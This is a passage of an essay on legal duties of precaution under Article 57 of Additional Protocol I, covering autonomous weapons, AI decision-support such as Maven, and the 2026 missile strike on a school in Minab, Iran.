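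To fill this gap, Margulies relies on the opening words of Article 57, which require "constant care" to spare civilians. He takes "constant" to mean at all times and at every level, and concludes that existing law requires the state itself to make systemic efforts, including giving its forces access to better video and AI. The US Air Force's Inspector General found, for example, that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to a mistaken drone strike in Kabul in August 2021.

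This duty is linked to capability, because Margulies expects states' efforts to vary widely with their resources. It is also weak, because it requires only good faith, which he calls a "relaxed standard". A state that had working software and didn't use it might violate the duty, but one that chose a cheaper system probably would not.

Rudesill's reading of the text is open to question. The Red Cross commentary defines the "military operations" to which constant care applies as activities carried out "with a view to combat". *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) reports that the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, took "constant" to mean that the duty continues throughout an operation. Those definitions fit the distribution of existing tools during a war better than purchases made years before it.

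A duty to use detection software should not permit dropping other checks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians are present at 300 of 1,000 proposed targets. Analysts alone miss them at 5 percent of those sites, or 15, and software alone misses them at 10 percent, or 30. If their mistakes are independent, using both leaves an average of 1.5 sites where the civilians are missed. Adding the software cuts the analysts' misses by 90 percent, but replacing the analysts with it doubles them. Real mistakes would overlap more, particularly if the analysts and the software both work from the same old photograph.

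### Who must take precautions, and when

Many critics think an autonomous weapon cannot comply with Article 57 because precautions need human judgement. The Red Cross takes this view, and Greece and Germany also support some requirement of human control. Jensen disagrees. He reads Article 57 as requiring an analysis but not specifying that a human must carry it out. The US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, took a similar position in 2019, saying that human control can help implement the rules but is not an end in itself.

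Jensen borrows an example from the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot flies to a target in bad weather. A targeting cell has already reviewed the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the guidance system steers it. The pilot never sees the target or checks the intelligence. Many people already share control over an attack like this, so removing the pilot would change less than critics suppose. Jensen spreads responsibility for precautions across commanders at every level and the people who develop, review and approve the weapon, and concludes that this leaves no accountability gap.

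That conclusion depends on a broad reading of "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and the drafting history supports only part of it. Several delegations at the conference that wrote the Protocol worried that the words put too much responsibility on junior officers, but according to the commentary, a large majority wanted to include those officers. The dispute was about military rank, not about engineers. Lubin doubts that the phrase covers even an intelligence analyst. In practice, each of the many people involved may also assume that somebody else has done the checking.

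Autonomy more clearly changes when people must take care. Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but the Israeli Harpy NG, a munition that searches for enemy radars, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, during which much could change below it. Jensen says autonomous weapons must be able to cancel an attack based on outside information or their own sensor data. Designers would have to build in that ability, and lawyers would have to test for it in the review that states conduct before fielding a weapon. Weapons that keep learning would need further reviews.

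Wood thinks deployment is the decisive moment. In his view, an autonomous weapon is not an agent and cannot "attack" in the legal sense. It carries out a process that a person has started. That person must know what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly and whether those limits are acceptable where it will be used.

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and an office building next door. He assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the command centre. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that the commander must use the drone unless there is an overriding need to keep it for another mission. This closely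 resembles Gross's duty to use drones and fits the version of Rudesill's thesis in which the rule stays fixed but its application becomes stricter.

An obvious objection is that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone singles them out and shoots them. Wood replies that the commander is attacking the command centre in both cases, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people.

But the Protocol also requires attackers to treat people of doubtful status as civilians, which is the rule behind Dill's strict duty of care. Wood applies it to wars against fighters without uniforms, where he says a conservative targeting program would treat people as civilians until there was conclusive evidence that they were taking part in the fighting. The same caution seems possible here, because the drone recognises uniforms very reliably and the commander could set it to ignore anyone without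 one. It would still kill the soldiers, but most of the cleaners and secretaries would survive. The drone would then be even more clearly the weapon that Article 57 requires, but the commander's duty would extend to its settings.

Jensen would go further and raise the standard of care itself, so that the law demanded the "best application possible" of its rules rather than the best that humans can manage. If machines became better than people at verifying targets, a military that had them could no longer defend its conduct by saying that its analysts had done as well as anyone could. This is only a proposal, and states do not agree on how much human control the present rules require.

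### More care or more strikes

As with drones, greater care in each attack may not help civilians overall if decision-support systems also multiply the number of attacks. The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the total reached 13,000 within a month.

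Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), see this as part of a trend they call "warification", in which belligerents stretch the law so that more people, places and objects count as targets. They argue that AI may produce more targets without making targeting more accurate. Software that looks for patterns may flag a vehicle because it moves oddly, and officers may treat the result as neutral and hesitate to challenge it. They also say that states go straight to the proportionality test, accepting some civilian deaths, and skip the slower precautions that should come first.

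Dorsey and Moffett's evidence is weaker than their argument. They cite about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran, but we cannot infer from this total how many people would have died without AI. It is roughly one death for every eight of the 13,000 targets, though the two numbers may cover different periods. They also describe AI systems as "stochastic parrots" without contextual understanding, which is a poor description of the models available in 2026.

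The concern about workload does not depend on that description. A team of analysts with 1,000 working hours a day can spend ten hours on each of 100 targets, or one hour on each of 1,000. With ten times as many targets, the share of strikes that are mistaken would have to fall by nine-tenths to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor quotes, says militaries currently use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. If so, they are not spending most of the time they save on checking targets.

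Megan Ezekannagha makes the opposing case in an article quoted in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026). Ezekannagha argues that AI can speed up counterfire (shooting back at enemy artillery) while improving target validation and reducing uncertainty, and that it does not change what the law requires.

Both sides may be right about the targets they have in mind. A gun that has just fired is plainly military and may move within minutes, so faster processing makes return fire more likely to hit the gun rather than whatever is there afterwards. A building on a target list stays where it is, but its use may change, and faster processing does not update an old record.

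### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran. They reportedly killed between 150 and about 180 people, including at least 123 children.

WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* reported that US Central Command, which was running the American operations, had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a person familiar with the military's preliminary finding. If that is correct, the missiles landed where they were aimed, and the failure was in verifying the target.

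The role of AI is disputed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error, rather than new technology, had probably caused the mistake. The newspaper also reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's account, says the warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform.

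In September, Bloomberg published a longer investigation citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline overstates the findings, since AI was one of several factors and the Pentagon itself had published nothing. Outlook India reported the same month, in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

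These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because software can work as designed while people trust it too much. If the warnings did appear, at least one piece of software was working properly and its users did not pay enough attention.

By 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. The head of Central Command had said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the general in charge submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had kept it since. In July they publicly demanded its release (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

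The greater care required depends partly on which account is right, but on any of them somebody should have looked at a recent image of the site. The target was a fixed building and the attackers chose the day the war began, so they had time to check. No new rule is needed, because Article 57 already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a force with good satellites can feasibly check a recent image. It does not follow that any particular officer broke the law. As Margulies points out, a commander in the field cannot research afresh every person an intelligence agency identifies as a target, and much the same is true of buildings.

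If CNN's sources are right, anyone who saw the warnings has a much weaker defence. An officer who received no alert might reasonably say that nobody knew the record was old, but one who saw an alert would need to explain why checking the record was impracticable. "Expediency" would be a poor reason unless delay would have caused a serious military disadvantage.

If over-reliance on AI contributed to the mistake, more care would have meant having enough analysts to check the output or striking fewer targets on the first day. Requiring this would limit the pace of a whole campaign to what its staff could verify, which goes beyond the usual approach of judging one attack at a time. If AI played no part, the military could instead be criticized for not using it to compare old records with newer images, which might have flagged the school.

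The United States had begun to build a system for this kind of checking. A programme launched in 2022 called for real-time mapping of civilians' locations and deeper analysis of risks before attacks, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that, according to current and former officials, the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Their assessment covered the whole period, not just this strike.

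Margulies uses the plan for that programme as an example of benchmarking, his proposal that states should set goals, explain policy changes and try to preserve or restore their own best past performance. Ending the programme looks bad by that measure. But benchmarking is a suggestion for future law, and the programme was a policy. To call its closure unlawful, a critic would have to accept Margulies's broader claim that constant care already obliges states to make systemic efforts, and show that what remained fell short of good faith.

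### Fighting without the technology

In *The Law of Armed Conflict – in the Dark* (2025), Blank argues that an attacker's obligations stay the same when the enemy jams or disables satellites, navigation and communications, even if better equipment increases what an attacker must do. A commander who normally verifies targets with a drone must still take feasible steps to verify them without it, but fewer steps will be feasible.

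Blank also says that a state's capabilities give it no additional obligations, but accepts that surveillance becomes a feasible precaution for a force that has it, and that the duty may therefore apply differently to the two sides. Blank's disagreement with Rudesill is largely about whether to call this a heavier obligation or the same obligation applied to better equipment.

The other limits on attack still apply in full when equipment fails. In the earlier example of a rocket launcher in a town, a guided bomb would be expected to kill two civilians and an unguided bomb ten. If jamming rules out the guided bomb, the commander may use the unguided one, because the example assumes that ten deaths would not be excessive. If anything above five were excessive, the commander would have to call off the attack. Blank cites the German military manual's position that in some situations an attacker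 may be unable to comply with the law without guided weapons. A force that loses its guided weapons may therefore have fewer targets it can lawfully attack.

Blank worries that commanders have relied on standard methods of estimating collateral damage for so long that many lack practice in judging proportionality themselves. Blank wants militaries to train without their usual systems and to consider what they can learn beforehand about civilians in an area. The public may also hold militaries to a stricter standard than the law does, since a military that has spent years advertising its precision will struggle to persuade people that a lower standard is acceptable once the satellites are down. Blank, quoting Schmitt, adds that such expectations can influence how people interpret the legal rules.

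Autonomous weapons make this harder, because jamming may cut the link after launch so that nobody can call the weapon back. A commander who expects jamming should set tight limits on where and for how long the weapon can operate, or not launch it. Jamming also gives militaries a reason to want autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone is of little use without its link.

In Blank's scenario, an enemy takes the capability away, but a state can also give it up by dismissing analysts or closing an office that tracks civilians. The officer planning an attack has much the same legal obligations either way, because which precautions are feasible depends on the capabilities available. The law would distinguish the two situations only if it placed a duty on the state itself, such as the one Margulies finds in the obligation of constant care.
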